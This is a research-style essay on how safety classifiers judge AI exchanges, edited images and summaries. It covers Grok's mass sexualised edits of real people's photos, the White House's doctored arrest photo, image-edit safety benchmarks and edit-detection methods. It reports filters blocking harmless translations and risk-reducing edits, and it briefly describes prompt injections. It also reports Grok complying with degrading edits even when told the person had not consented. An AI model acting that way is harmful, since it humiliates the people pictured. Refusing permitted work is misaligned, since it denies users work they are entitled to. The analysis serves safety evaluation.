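The reply about Philadelphia harms nobody. If the classifier is meant to decide whether to show a reply, the low score is correct and the label is wrong. If it is meant to find users who write hate speech, it missed one, but an input-only classifier could do that job. In either case, the classifier should have flagged the reply that repeats the insult.

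The paper's main result depends on the same labels. Kezins and colleagues drew boxes around the classifier's internal representations of the harmful exchanges, then calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. The score rises with a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the minimum is always at a corner they can compute directly. Every arrangement of boxes they tried contained points that the classifier would pass. The mathematics is sound, but the result shows a danger only to the extent that the boxes enclose exchanges someone would want to block.

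Labels like these also affect what a classifier learns. If an exchange is labeled harmful whenever its prompt is harmful, the label never depends on the response, and the operator may end up with a classifier that works like an input-only one but costs more to run.

Mishra and colleagues judge a response by whether it complies with a malicious intent. Of their 6,000 prompts, 53% carry a malicious label, but only 8.5% got a harmful response from any of the seven models. The labels for prompts and responses agreed on just 50.5% of pairs, about what a coin flip would give. The gap would probably be smaller for harmful requests alone, which make up only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts. The rest are prompt injections, which try to override a system's instructions, and a model that ignores one and gives an ordinary answer has produced a harmless response.

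People disagree even when the question is clear. Two annotators checked 1,050 of the pairs and gave the same label to 93% of them, but they agreed much less on which pairs were harmful. One marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103, and the figures imply that they agreed on only 93 of the 171 that at least one of them had marked. A detector that matched one annotator perfectly would therefore look quite poor when judged by the other's labels.

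Another awkward case is a reply that only repeats the prompt. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a test of systems that judge harmfulness, includes such replies to harmful requests. They give the user nothing new, so they shouldn't count as help. But if the prompt was a racist joke, the assistant is now repeating it in its own voice, and an operator might reasonably not want to show that reply.

### Text the user already has

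The tenant with the threatening letter wants a translation that repeats the threat, and a content moderator may need a chatbot to sort hundreds of abusive messages. OpenAI makes an exception for translating, classifying or correcting text the user supplies, and lists content moderation and annotation among the legitimate reasons for it. The exception covers only information, so calling a forbidden action a "translation" does not permit an assistant to take it.

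That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The notes list changes on matters such as teenage users and false premises but none on transformed text, so the rule probably still stands, though both revisions included small unspecified edits that may have changed its wording. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document a "formal framework for model behavior", so the rule shows what OpenAI intends, not how often its models comply.

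Enforcing the exception requires comparing the prompt with the response, for example to detect that a translated set of instructions contains a step the original lacked. An exchange classifier has both texts and could in principle learn to do this. A guard that only checks for dangerous content would flag both a faithful translation and an improved one. A system that scores the prompt first, as Anthropic's does, may stop the exchange before there is a translation to compare, because the prompt contains the harmful text.

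Limited evidence suggests that filters block innocent translations. Drupal's *Default prompt flagged with content violation*, a bug report for the web-publishing software, describes a translation tool whose requests Microsoft's Azure content filter rejected. A warning in the tool's own instructions, not the text to translate, set off the filter. The warning told the model to discard any text that tried to trick it, treating that text as a prompt injection. When the user deleted the warning, the translation went through.

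A bug report can't show how often this happens, and the averages from real traffic don't help much. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues give a separate false positive rate for translating or analysing harmful text. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a historian or a safety officer translating a document about chemical weapons. Blocking all of these conversations would add only 0.01 percentage points to a filter's overall flag rate, so even a filter with a rate of 0.05% could be blocking every one of them.

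## When is an edited picture harmful although the picture alone is not?

An edited picture can wrong the person in it, who never agreed to the change. It can also mislead people who take it for a record of what happened. The biggest known case of wronging the people pictured is Grok's editing of photos on X around New Year 2026. Nobody knows how many people were wronged, because the main attempts to count the harm covered only the finished pictures.

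### What users asked of Grok

Users could summon Grok's public account on X by mentioning it under someone else's post. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later, Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

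The requests were short and repetitive. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European organisation AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found that words such as "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini" recurred often. *Grok'd*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examines 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January. About 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexual. Requests about men more often aimed to humiliate, for example by making a man look fat or dressing him as a terrorist. CIR searched by keyword, so these shares can't describe Grok's traffic as a whole. More than half of the requests used similar or repeated wording, and even a crude phrase filter would have stopped many of them.

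On 9 January, X limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly did not fulfil requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its separate app and website kept producing sexual images. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that people in minimal attire appeared in about half of Grok's pictures on X at the turn of the year and in under 10% by 13–14 January. Much of that drop must have come before the announcement, so X had probably already begun adding safeguards.

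### Three million of what?

The highest count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It used an AI tool to help class 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, about three million of all the images would be sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the definition, which includes anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing".

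The New York Times used two AI models, one to find pictures of women and another to judge whether a picture was sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand.

| Who counted | Pictures examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexual pictures of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
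| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or 3 million |

The two totals are closer than they look. Almost two million of CCDH's three million pictures showed women, which is near the newspaper's figure. The newspaper also called its estimate conservative.

Sampling error is not the problem either. For a random sample of 20,000, the 95% margin is

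1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0066,

or about 30,000 pictures either way on a total of three million. The estimate for children is rougher, because CCDH found only 101 sexualised pictures of them in its sample. Scaled up, that is about 23,000, with a margin of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. These margins allow for the luck of the draw and leave out any mistakes the AI tool made.

The totals don't show how many of the pictures wronged someone. CCDH noted that it had not analysed the original photos or the prompts, so it could not tell which pictures were edits, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had agreed. In effect, all three counts ran an output-only classifier over Grok's pictures. CCDH's definition covers both Musk's picture of himself in a bikini and a picture of a woman who does not exist.

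The number of harmful edits could also be higher than three million, because an edit can degrade someone without being sexual. Bouchaud found a user asking Grok to put a teenage girl in an SS uniform, and AI Forensics gives the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. Neither edit would normally meet CCDH's definition.

Some accounts soon omitted this caveat. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) refers to "around 3 million non-consensual sexualized images". Conger and colleagues also write of a "burst of nonconsensual images", though their method, like CCDH's, could not establish consent.

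They may still be right about most of the pictures. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, nearly all of them replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person summoning Grok had not written the original post. But this figure covers every kind of mention, including ordinary questions. Bouchaud identified only "at least a quarter" of the mentions as requests for images, although AI Forensics later described all 50,000 that way. Also, the person who posted a photo is not necessarily the person in it.

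A better count would sample conversations on X, each of which should contain the posted photo, the request and Grok's reply. An annotator could then record whether Grok had changed a real person's clothing or pose and who had asked for it. This would have been easiest in the first days, because by 15 January only 29% of the sexualised pictures of children in CCDH's sample were still up, according to Engadget.

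Another approach is to look for traces of editing in the picture itself. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines 80,366 posts with images or videos from the forum 4chan. The researchers first kept only the sexually explicit images, then searched them for fully synthetic pictures, and finally for photos in which software had altered parts of the body. The last step looks for the edit without needing the original. But the first step would probably discard most bikini pictures, and none of the steps can show whether the person pictured consented.

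### Consent is in neither picture

A woman who posts a photo of herself may welcome one edit and not another, so the photo alone doesn't show whether she agreed to an edit. Bouchaud describes teenage girls who posted photos of themselves and asked Grok for something innocent, such as "depict me as a ballerina". Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests for the same photos, and Grok carried them out, although the girls had agreed only to the edits they had asked for.

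A classifier should give little weight to a user's claim that the person pictured consented, because anyone can type "she said it's fine". An admission that she did not agree is much more informative, since a user has little reason to make it up. After X announced its restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested how Grok responded to such admissions. It sometimes produced sexualised pictures even when the prompt said that the person had not agreed, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026).

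A classifier must usually rely on indirect signs. It can check whether the photo seems to show a real person, whether the edit removes clothing or makes the pose more sexual, and what the instruction asks for. On a social network, it can also check whether the person requesting the edit posted the photo. A private app has no post to check, and users upload a stranger's photo the same way they upload their own.

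The leotards show why checking for a change in clothing is more useful than checking a list of garments. A filter that looks for bikinis passes a leotard, but one that compares the two pictures can detect that a woman who wore a winter coat in the first wears much less in the second. The comparison also produces false alarms, because a swimwear shop may have a model's permission to show her in next season's range, or a woman may want to see how a bikini would look on her before she buys it.

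X's rule forbids the edit whether or not the person agreed, which avoids the question of consent. That seems sensible for an account that answers strangers in public, because the rule protects people from humiliation and only inconveniences those whose requests are refused. A tool built for clothing shops could hardly adopt the same rule.

### The tears in the arrest photo

On 22 January 2026, federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service. At 10:21 that morning, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem posted a photo of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks composed. At 10:54 the White House posted the same photo, altered to show her sobbing, with tears running down her cheeks, and did not disclose the change. In *FAKE Photo Shows Activist Nekima Levy Armstrong Crying During Arrest*, an article for the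 fact-checking site Lead Stories, Thompson (2026) laid one version over the other and found the officer's body and the background unchanged. The White House version also darkened her skin, according to *Beware* (2026), from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation.

Levy Armstrong's husband had filmed the arrest, and she does not appear to cry at any point in his video, which runs for more than seven minutes (Brook and Raza, *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, 2026). A White House spokesman replied with a post that included the words "The memes will continue" when Lead Stories asked about the alteration.

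People do cry when police arrest them, so there would be no reason for a filter to block such a picture. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) describes tests with SynthID, Google's system for using hidden watermarks to recognise pictures that its AI tools have made or altered. The first test indicated that Google's tools had changed the photo, but a later one classed it as authentic. Google could not explain the difference, so it is still unclear which tool the White House used. But anyone who put the two posts side by side could see that the tears had been added, and Thompson had done so by the end of the day.

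Consent matters less here than it did with Grok. If Levy Armstrong had agreed to have the tears added, people who saw the post would still have believed something false about her arrest. A clear label would have corrected most of that, but a label on Yukari's picture would have helped her little, because a bikini picture can humiliate someone even when every viewer knows it is fake.

Noem's version was also edited, with the officer's face blurred. The blur hides who made the arrest, but no viewer would mistake it for his real face. The tears are a smaller visual change but much more misleading. Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer, told The Intercept that some people might read Levy Armstrong's apparent fear as guilt, which could prejudice her case. Another defence lawyer, Ron Kuby, doubted that a judge would impose any meaningful sanction over the picture.

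### Taking something out of the picture

An edit can also falsify a record by removing something. Suppose a council publishes a photo of a planning meeting after someone has erased the property developer from the table, or a driver sends an insurer a crash photo with the junction's stop sign erased. The edited photos look like an ordinary meeting and an ordinary junction, so a checker would need the originals to notice the change.

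The size of an edit is a poor guide to its harm. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) includes a small set of real photos partly altered with the image generator Midjourney, and compares 25 of them with their originals. The most common edit, with nine cases, was swapping one person for another. It changed a median of only 12.7% of the pixels because the rest of the scene stayed the same. New backgrounds changed much more. Yet a new background in a profile photo may mislead nobody, while a different face in a photo of a council meeting could matter a great deal.

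Whether an edited picture is harmful depends on how someone uses it. Many people erase strangers from their holiday photos, but the same edit to a council's photo of a meeting hides who attended. The caption that turns the picture into a false record may be added a week after the edit, too late for the editing tool to block it. The website that publishes the photo has the caption but often doesn't have the original.

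### What the law counts as the wrong

A law can define the wrong by the resulting picture or by the act of altering someone's likeness. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 combines elements of both. Its definition of a "digital forgery" includes pictures made by "adapting, modifying, manipulating, or altering" a real one, but the result must also be intimate, and a reasonable person must be unable to tell it from an authentic picture. According to *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Willkie, "intimate" means that the picture shows the genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, or sexually explicit conduct. This doesn't include swimwear, so an ordinary edit that puts someone in a bikini would probably fall outside the act. For adults, the publication must also cause harm or be intended to, and the picture must not be a matter of public concern.

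The British offence of sharing such pictures covers more. According to CIR, it applies to AI-made images that expose the genitals, breasts or buttocks, including through underwear or wet or transparent clothing. That would include many of the pictures users asked Grok for, though the offence again doesn't list opaque bikinis. Both laws depend on what the picture shows, so neither would cover the hijab, the SS uniform or Levy Armstrong's tears.

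A draft of the EU's directive on violence against women, quoted by AI Forensics, came closer to defining the act. It targets "producing or manipulating" material so that someone appears to engage in sexual activities without having consented. But it applies only if the picture is sexual and the person who made it shares it with many people. AI Forensics objects to the sharing requirement and argues that definitions based on sexually explicit content miss harms such as the hijab picture.

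A law against altering anyone's likeness without permission would cover all of these examples, but it would also cover a cartoonish picture of a president and a birthday joke among friends. It would need exceptions for satire and harmless fun, and applying them takes context that a classifier rarely has. The law would also not cover the stop sign, because a stop sign is not a person's likeness.

These definitions also affect which pictures Grok will make. Its developer, xAI, said it would block such pictures where they are illegal, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI*, so the same edit may be allowed in one country and blocked in another.

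The British regulator Ofcom has yet to decide whether X broke the law. It opened a case on 12 January 2026 and later announced tests of Grok on X using its own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology regulation. On 14 October it set aside the part about protecting children from pornography, after X had fixed a gap in its age checks, but kept the part about illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described this as a new phase in which Ofcom would reach a decision. Ofcom's own *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the regulator was still gathering evidence and had not issued even a provisional finding. In early December the case remained open, with another update due by the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a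 breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The case concerns X and not xAI, which Ofcom found to be outside its jurisdiction in this investigation. CIR reads the law as covering an image generator only when it is part of a service where users share content. A picture that breaks the rules on X might therefore not break them on Grok's own website.

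## How well do image-editing systems judge the photo, the instruction and the result together?

An image-editing system can check the uploaded photo, the instruction and the finished picture separately or together. Most published tests measure whether a system accepts or refuses a request. Far fewer test how well a model compares the finished picture with the original, although that is the only way to find a harmful change that nobody asked for.

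### OpenAI's four checks

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a colleague to ChatGPT Images 2.5 and asks to see him in handcuffs. OpenAI's system card from September 2026 describes four checks on such a request: on the text, on the uploaded photo, on the two together, and on the finished picture. The last check may be an output-only classifier, since OpenAI doesn't say whether that check also uses the uploaded photo.

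OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures and sorted the results into three groups. The two models it tested for Images 2.5 were Sunburst and Flare.

| | Harmless picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5, Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

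The last column overstates how well the checks work, because about three-quarters of the prompts led to a harmless picture and left nothing to block. Of the other 23% for Sunburst, the checks missed about 5%. By the same calculation, the share missed is under 1% for sexual content, about 6% for a mixed category that includes compromising pictures of real people, and about 22% for a category that covers violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. The true shares may be higher, since some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures anyway.

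The improvement over Images 2.0 could be due to chance. For sexual content, the percentages are consistent with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0 on a set of 193 prompts. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in how often the systems showed forbidden pictures is statistically significant.

OpenAI doesn't report results for edits separately, so the test can't show how well the combined check of photo and instruction works. OpenAI also doesn't report a false positive rate for ordinary requests.

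### Nine instructions for 660 pictures

Yang and colleagues tested edits directly with their EditSafetyBench collection, published in November 2026. They took 30 safe and 30 unsafe pictures from each of 11 categories, such as violence, hate and political content, and combined every picture with the same nine instructions, of which three are neutral, three are risk-reducing and three are unsafe. The paper only summarizes the unsafe instructions, which are to make the unsafe content more prominent, add unsafe elements, or make the unsafe content persuasive.

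This gave 5,940 pairs of picture and instruction. The researchers sent them all to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen editor. They ran Qwen both through Alibaba's online service and on their own computers. The table shows the share of requests that each system blocked, which was zero for the local copy of Qwen.

| Instruction | Picture | Gemini | GPT | Qwen online |
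|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Safe | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Neutral | Unsafe | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Risk-reducing | Safe | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Risk-reducing | Unsafe | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

Gemini blocked 87.1% of the unsafe instructions and GPT blocked 81.6%, counting safe and unsafe pictures together. Whether the picture was safe changed these rates by only 0.4 points for Gemini and 0.2 for GPT. Yang and colleagues conclude that these systems are "text-aware, vision-blind".

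Part of that small gap is arithmetic. With neutral instructions, Gemini allowed 89.4% of requests on safe pictures and 75.8% on unsafe ones. Suppose a separate picture filter had the same proportional effect when the instruction was unsafe. Gemini allowed 13.1% of those requests on safe pictures, so on unsafe pictures it would allow

13.1% × 75.8 / 89.4 ≈ 11.1%,

which is a gap of only 2 points. With 990 requests in each group, the margin of error on such a gap is about 3 points. Gemini's results are therefore roughly what two separate filters would produce, one for text and one for pictures. That still supports the complaint that the system doesn't consider the two together, but "vision-blind" goes too far.

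Another result in the paper suggests that the picture affects whether GPT blocks an instruction. When the researchers ran the same instructions on 200 everyday photos, GPT blocked 68.5% of the unsafe instructions, compared with 81.5% on the benchmark's safe pictures. Those safe pictures often share a theme with the unsafe ones, which seems to have made GPT more cautious.

Alibaba's online service has the opposite pattern. An unsafe picture raised the share of requests blocked by about 10 points every time, while the instruction made almost no difference. The service blocked 61.9% of the requests on unsafe sexual pictures, and those blocks made up nearly half of its blocks on unsafe pictures. This looks much more like a nudity filter than the basic text filtering that Yang and colleagues infer from the results.

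The benchmark counts refusing an unsafe instruction as a success, whatever the picture shows. That makes sense for instructions to add unsafe content, but less for instructions to make it more prominent, since a holiday photo has none. A system that considered both the photo and the instruction would have little reason to refuse in that case. GPT allowed 33% of the requests to make unsafe content prominent and none of the requests to add it. Yang and colleagues suspect that GPT reacts to particular words.

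EditSafetyBench uses the same instructions for every picture, so any difference in treatment must come from the picture. But none of those instructions names a specific change. The benchmark therefore includes nothing like the request that strangers made about Yukari's photo, where the picture was innocent and the harm lay in what the requested edit would do to the woman in it.

The benchmark also records only whether a system returned a picture, so an allowed request may have produced a harmless one. The two American models are older or smaller than the current ones, and we can't assume the results hold for Images 2.5, which checks the photo and instruction together.

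### When the edit would reduce harm

A journalist might want to blur an injured protester's face before publishing a photo of him. EditSafetyBench includes a request to blur "sensitive, private, or identifying visual details". On unsafe pictures, Gemini and GPT each blocked about a fifth of such risk-reducing edits, and only a slightly larger share of neutral edits. A system that took into account how an edit would change the picture should block risk-reducing edits much less often than neutral ones.

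Some refusals may be sensible. A blurred picture can still be illegal, and the model may blur the wrong part. But Gemini and GPT also blocked about 11% and 7% of the neutral and risk-reducing edits to safe pictures. On the 200 everyday photos they blocked 3.6% and 0.7%. (Yang and colleagues compare these last figures with 14.0% and 11.5%, which include risk-reducing edits to unsafe pictures.)

The right response to a request for a neutral edit to an unsafe picture is harder to determine. Brightening a war photo adds no new harm and is routine work for a news desk, while sharpening a hateful or sexual picture may help it spread. Yang and colleagues count a refusal as good but concede that the right answer depends on the service and its policy. Gemini's 24.2% therefore doesn't measure how often Gemini handled these cases correctly.

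The results also depend on the category of the picture. GPT allowed 70.4% of the requests on unsafe political pictures and Gemini allowed 34.8%. However, the benchmark counts politicians, ballot boxes and protests as political content, so GPT isn't obviously the worse system. The results for sexual pictures are clearer, and both systems did respond to what the pictures showed. GPT allowed 60.4% of the requests on safe pictures in that category and 14.8% on unsafe ones.

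### One picture under five policies

Since services disagree about what to forbid, some newer guardrails take the policy as an input. Piao, Yan and colleagues (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, 2026) tested how well such guardrails follow a policy that is new to them. To build their collection, SafeEditBench, they had Google's image editor Nano Banana change only the offending part of unsafe pictures, for example turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the resulting 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures under five policies.

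The policies range from one that none of the pictures violate to one that forbids a kiss and makes 59% of the pictures unsafe. A guardrail receives one picture and the text of one policy, and must answer "safe" or "unsafe". For four of the policies, the score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Under a fairly conventional policy, the specialised guardrail QwenGuard-7B reached an F1 of 66%, but under a permissive one it fell to 14%. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-VL-7B did better, with 71% and 21%. Low scores under permissive policies are partly expected, because few pictures break them and each false alarm therefore lowers precision more. Llama Guard had 100% accuracy under the policy that allowed every picture and an F1 of zero under three of the others, which is consistent with a filter that almost never flags anything.

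Under the strictest policy, every model in the paper's main comparison scored below a filter that simply flagged every picture. Such a filter would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 59%, for an F1 of 74%, while the best model got 73%. A model that Piao and colleagues fine-tuned on the strictest policy reached 84% on it, but another that they fine-tuned on the most permissive policy labelled everything safe. Their own method, which used reinforcement learning on additional edited pictures, scored 49.4% overall, barely above the 48.7% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

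These results concern output-only classifiers, even though the pictures come from edits. The guardrail never receives the original and edited pictures together, and some policies require both. Even the most permissive policy in the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* forbids posts with "doctored images of a specific user" that aim to humiliate the person and call for harassment. A guardrail with only the final picture often can't detect whether someone doctored it.

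### Why subtracting the pictures doesn't work

The obvious way to find an edit is to compare each pixel's red, green and blue values in the two pictures and mark the pixel as changed if any value differs by more than a threshold. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) estimates where an edit took place by using a threshold of 15 on a scale from 0 to 255, then keeping the largest connected patch of changed pixels.

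Comparing the photo and the result pixel by pixel works if the software alters some pixels and copies the rest. Many AI editors instead generate the whole picture again, using the original as a guide, so even the parts that look untouched consist of new pixels. If a striped shirt moves two pixels to the left and its stripes are two pixels wide, the dark and light pixels swap places. The comparison program then marks the whole shirt as changed, although no viewer would notice a difference. The program may also miss an edit that replaces beige cloth with skin of nearly the same colour, because the pixels change too little to be marked.

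*Overpainting* (Sartor, Georgiev and colleagues, 2026) found that 42.7% of more than 22,000 edits made with the model FLUX.1 Kontext slightly moved or warped the whole picture. In a separate test with 180 edits, only 56% of the pictures from Google's Nano Banana still lined up with the original when the prompt described where to make the change. On average, the model also altered 12.9% of the pixels in areas it should have left alone.

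In an example from *Less Supervision, Better Generalization* (2026), three newer editors were asked to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi and keep the scene consistent. Their edits also changed the viewpoint, textures, light and shadows elsewhere in the picture. Some of these changes are part of a realistic edit, since a taxi casts a smaller shadow than a bus. A map of pixel differences can't distinguish those changes from ones that matter.

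A trained network can do much better than subtraction. Sartor and colleagues adapted a background-removal network to take both pictures. They set its starting weights so that it would roughly subtract one picture from the other, then trained it on artificial pairs made by pasting an object into a photo. They also added noise and brightness changes to both pictures so that the network would learn to ignore such differences.

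In a very small test on ten edits that the researchers had marked by hand, the network reached an F1 of 0.955 for finding the edited pixels, compared with 0.733 for simple subtraction and 0.841 for subtraction with the specks cleaned up. The network finds only where the edit is, so something else has to work out what changed and whether it matters.

### Can a vision-language model spot the difference?

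A vision-language model can process images as well as text, so an operator can show it the original and edited photos and ask what changed. Early results were poor. In *EditInspector* (2025), people found six differences per edit on average, while models listed between one and about three. At most 12% of the differences a model listed were correct, and at least 58% did not exist. Models detected additions better than removals, and most were up to three times as likely to report no difference when the edit fitted the scene. Both weaknesses would make it harder for a model to detect that a stop sign had been erased from an ordinary junction.

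Models have improved since then, though how much depends on the question. *VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,756 multiple-choice questions about pairs of pictures. Each question offers the real difference, two plausible false ones and "no difference". The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. Questions about added or removed objects have their own column and also count towards the next one. The last row gives the results for a rule that picks an answer by its capital letters and punctuation, without using the pictures.

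| Model | Object added or removed | All changes of content | Text in the picture | Colour, noise, texture or light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 90.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 88.1 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.6 | 88.8 | 92.3 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 83.5 | 86.0 | 85.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 68.7 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 40.7 |
| Capitals and punctuation only | 61.2 | about 45 | 33.5 | about 31 |

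All of these models except Grok score lowest in the first column, which matters most for edits that falsify a record. Its scores are also the least trustworthy, because many of the right answers can be guessed from how the benchmark's makers wrote them. The rule got 61.2% right without seeing any picture, almost the same as GPT-5.4. Models did better when part of a picture changed colour, with a top score of 95.9%. This is encouraging for edits like the darkening of Levy Armstrong's skin, although the benchmark doesn't test that case.

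The last column mostly covers changes to the whole frame. Grok 4.3 correctly answered only 5.3% of the questions about noise or resolution, well below chance, because it often answered that nothing had changed. This failure may not matter much for a safety monitor, because AI editors disturb the whole frame anyway and a useful monitor has to ignore faint noise.

Multiple choice makes the task easier because the right answer is among the options. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models no options and asked them to list the differences between two screenshots of a web page. To make each pair, they changed one visual property in the page's code, such as line spacing. Gemini 3.1 Pro again came first, but it found only 40.7% of the changes and 22.7% of the hardest ones. It reported a change in 1.6% of the pairs that had none.

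The size of a change hardly predicted whether the models in *DiffSpot* found it. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 87% of the cases where whole rows of text had moved, but the best result for changes to colour gradients was 26.7%. The researchers kept only pairs of web page images in which every pixel outside the altered element was identical, so subtracting one image from the other would have detected every change, including those the models missed, with no false alarms. Subtraction breaks down on AI-edited photos, where a model's ability to recognise objects is most useful.

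The false alarm rate of 1.6% probably won't hold for photos, because the unchanged screenshots were exact copies, whereas an edited photo always differs from its original in many small ways. *VDiff-Bench* can't provide a rate for photos either, since every pair in it contains a real change. A fair estimate would need photos that an AI editor had regenerated without changing anything a person would care about.

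*MinCU* (Mu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 pairs of photos that differ by one small change, such as a moved object. The models had to describe the change and draw a box around it in both photos, and most could not do both. A small model that the researchers trained for the task beat much larger general ones, so training can help considerably. The test photos were cleaner than ordinary edits because the researchers had filtered them. They discarded roughly one in eight of about 13,800 edits because the editor had ignored the instruction or changed something else, and later checks removed more.

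Test pairs can also differ in too many ways. *CompoSET* (Delisle, 2026) reports that in earlier tests of whether models match pictures to captions, an average of 97% of the pixels change between the two pictures in a pair. A model can then do well by noticing that the scene is different. In Delisle's own pairs, a single controlled edit changes 8% of the pixels.

None of these tests covers harm, and a safety monitor's task is easier in one respect, because it can check whether the person now wears less without listing every difference between the two pictures. Replacing a dress with a bikini is also a much larger change than most of those in *DiffSpot*. This evidence suggests that comparing the two pictures should catch most edits like the one to Yukari's photo but would more often miss smaller ones, such as an erased sign or a lowered neckline. Newer models than those tested are now available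 and may do better.

### From a difference to a verdict

A system that notices a change must still judge whether it is harmful. Developers already use vision-language models to grade image editors, and the graders in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* see the original, the instruction and the result. They give up to ten points each for following the instruction, for the quality of the edit and for preserving the other details. An edit that lowers a neckline when nobody requested it should lose points for preservation. But a convincing edit that puts Yukari in a bikini could get full marks, because it does what the stranger asked and changes nothing else.

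*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that both understand and generate images, comes closer to what a monitor needs. Its grader also receives the original image, the instruction and the generated image, and must compare them carefully. The grading prompt requires a verdict based "primarily and decisively" on the generated image, using the original only to identify what is new. The grader should flag any image in a forbidden category, whatever the user intended.

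That works for an edit that adds gore to a street scene. But if swimwear isn't a forbidden category, the grader should pass the bikini picture, even after detecting that Yukari was wearing a dress in the original photo. The grader would catch it only if the policy forbade the change itself, as X's rule against editing real people into revealing clothing does.

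## How do summaries mislead without looking wrong?

A good summary leaves out most of the original, so a missing sentence doesn't suggest a problem the way a missing stop sign would to someone comparing two photos. But the summary of the mouse study was misleading because it left out just two words.

### How removing words can add a claim

The table gives an example of each common distortion. The examples about the diabetes drug, coffee, government communicators and healthy choices come from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). The burger example comes from *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2026), a study of news summaries. The other four are made up.

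| Distortion | Original | Summary | Does it add a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a condition | At two set doses, a drug beat placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | The drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for them | Yes |
| Making a past finding general | Coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them | Yes, a mild one |
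| Turning description into advice | The findings "have immediate implications for government communicators" | "Government communicators should consider" more formal designs | Yes |
| Shifting a quantity | Pain eased in 38 of 100 patients | Pain eased in most patients | Yes |
| Hiding the starting point | The risk fell from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 | The drug halved the risk | No |
| Turning a link into a cause | Each healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes | Each healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" | Yes |
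| Reversing cause and effect | Loneliness led people to use the app more | Using the app made people lonelier | Yes |
| Changing the tone | Donkey and goat meat "have been sold as burgers and sausages" | "A growing scandal" over meat products | Yes |
| Changing the emphasis | Most patients improved, and 2 of 200 had a stroke | Most patients improved | No |

Dropping a condition adds a claim, even though it looks like an omission. If a drug works over 26 weeks, it doesn't follow that it works in general, so a summary that leaves out the 26 weeks claims more than its source. Leaving out a separate fact only makes the summary less complete. For example, if a drug lowers blood sugar and has no effect on weight, a summary can mention only the blood sugar and still be true.

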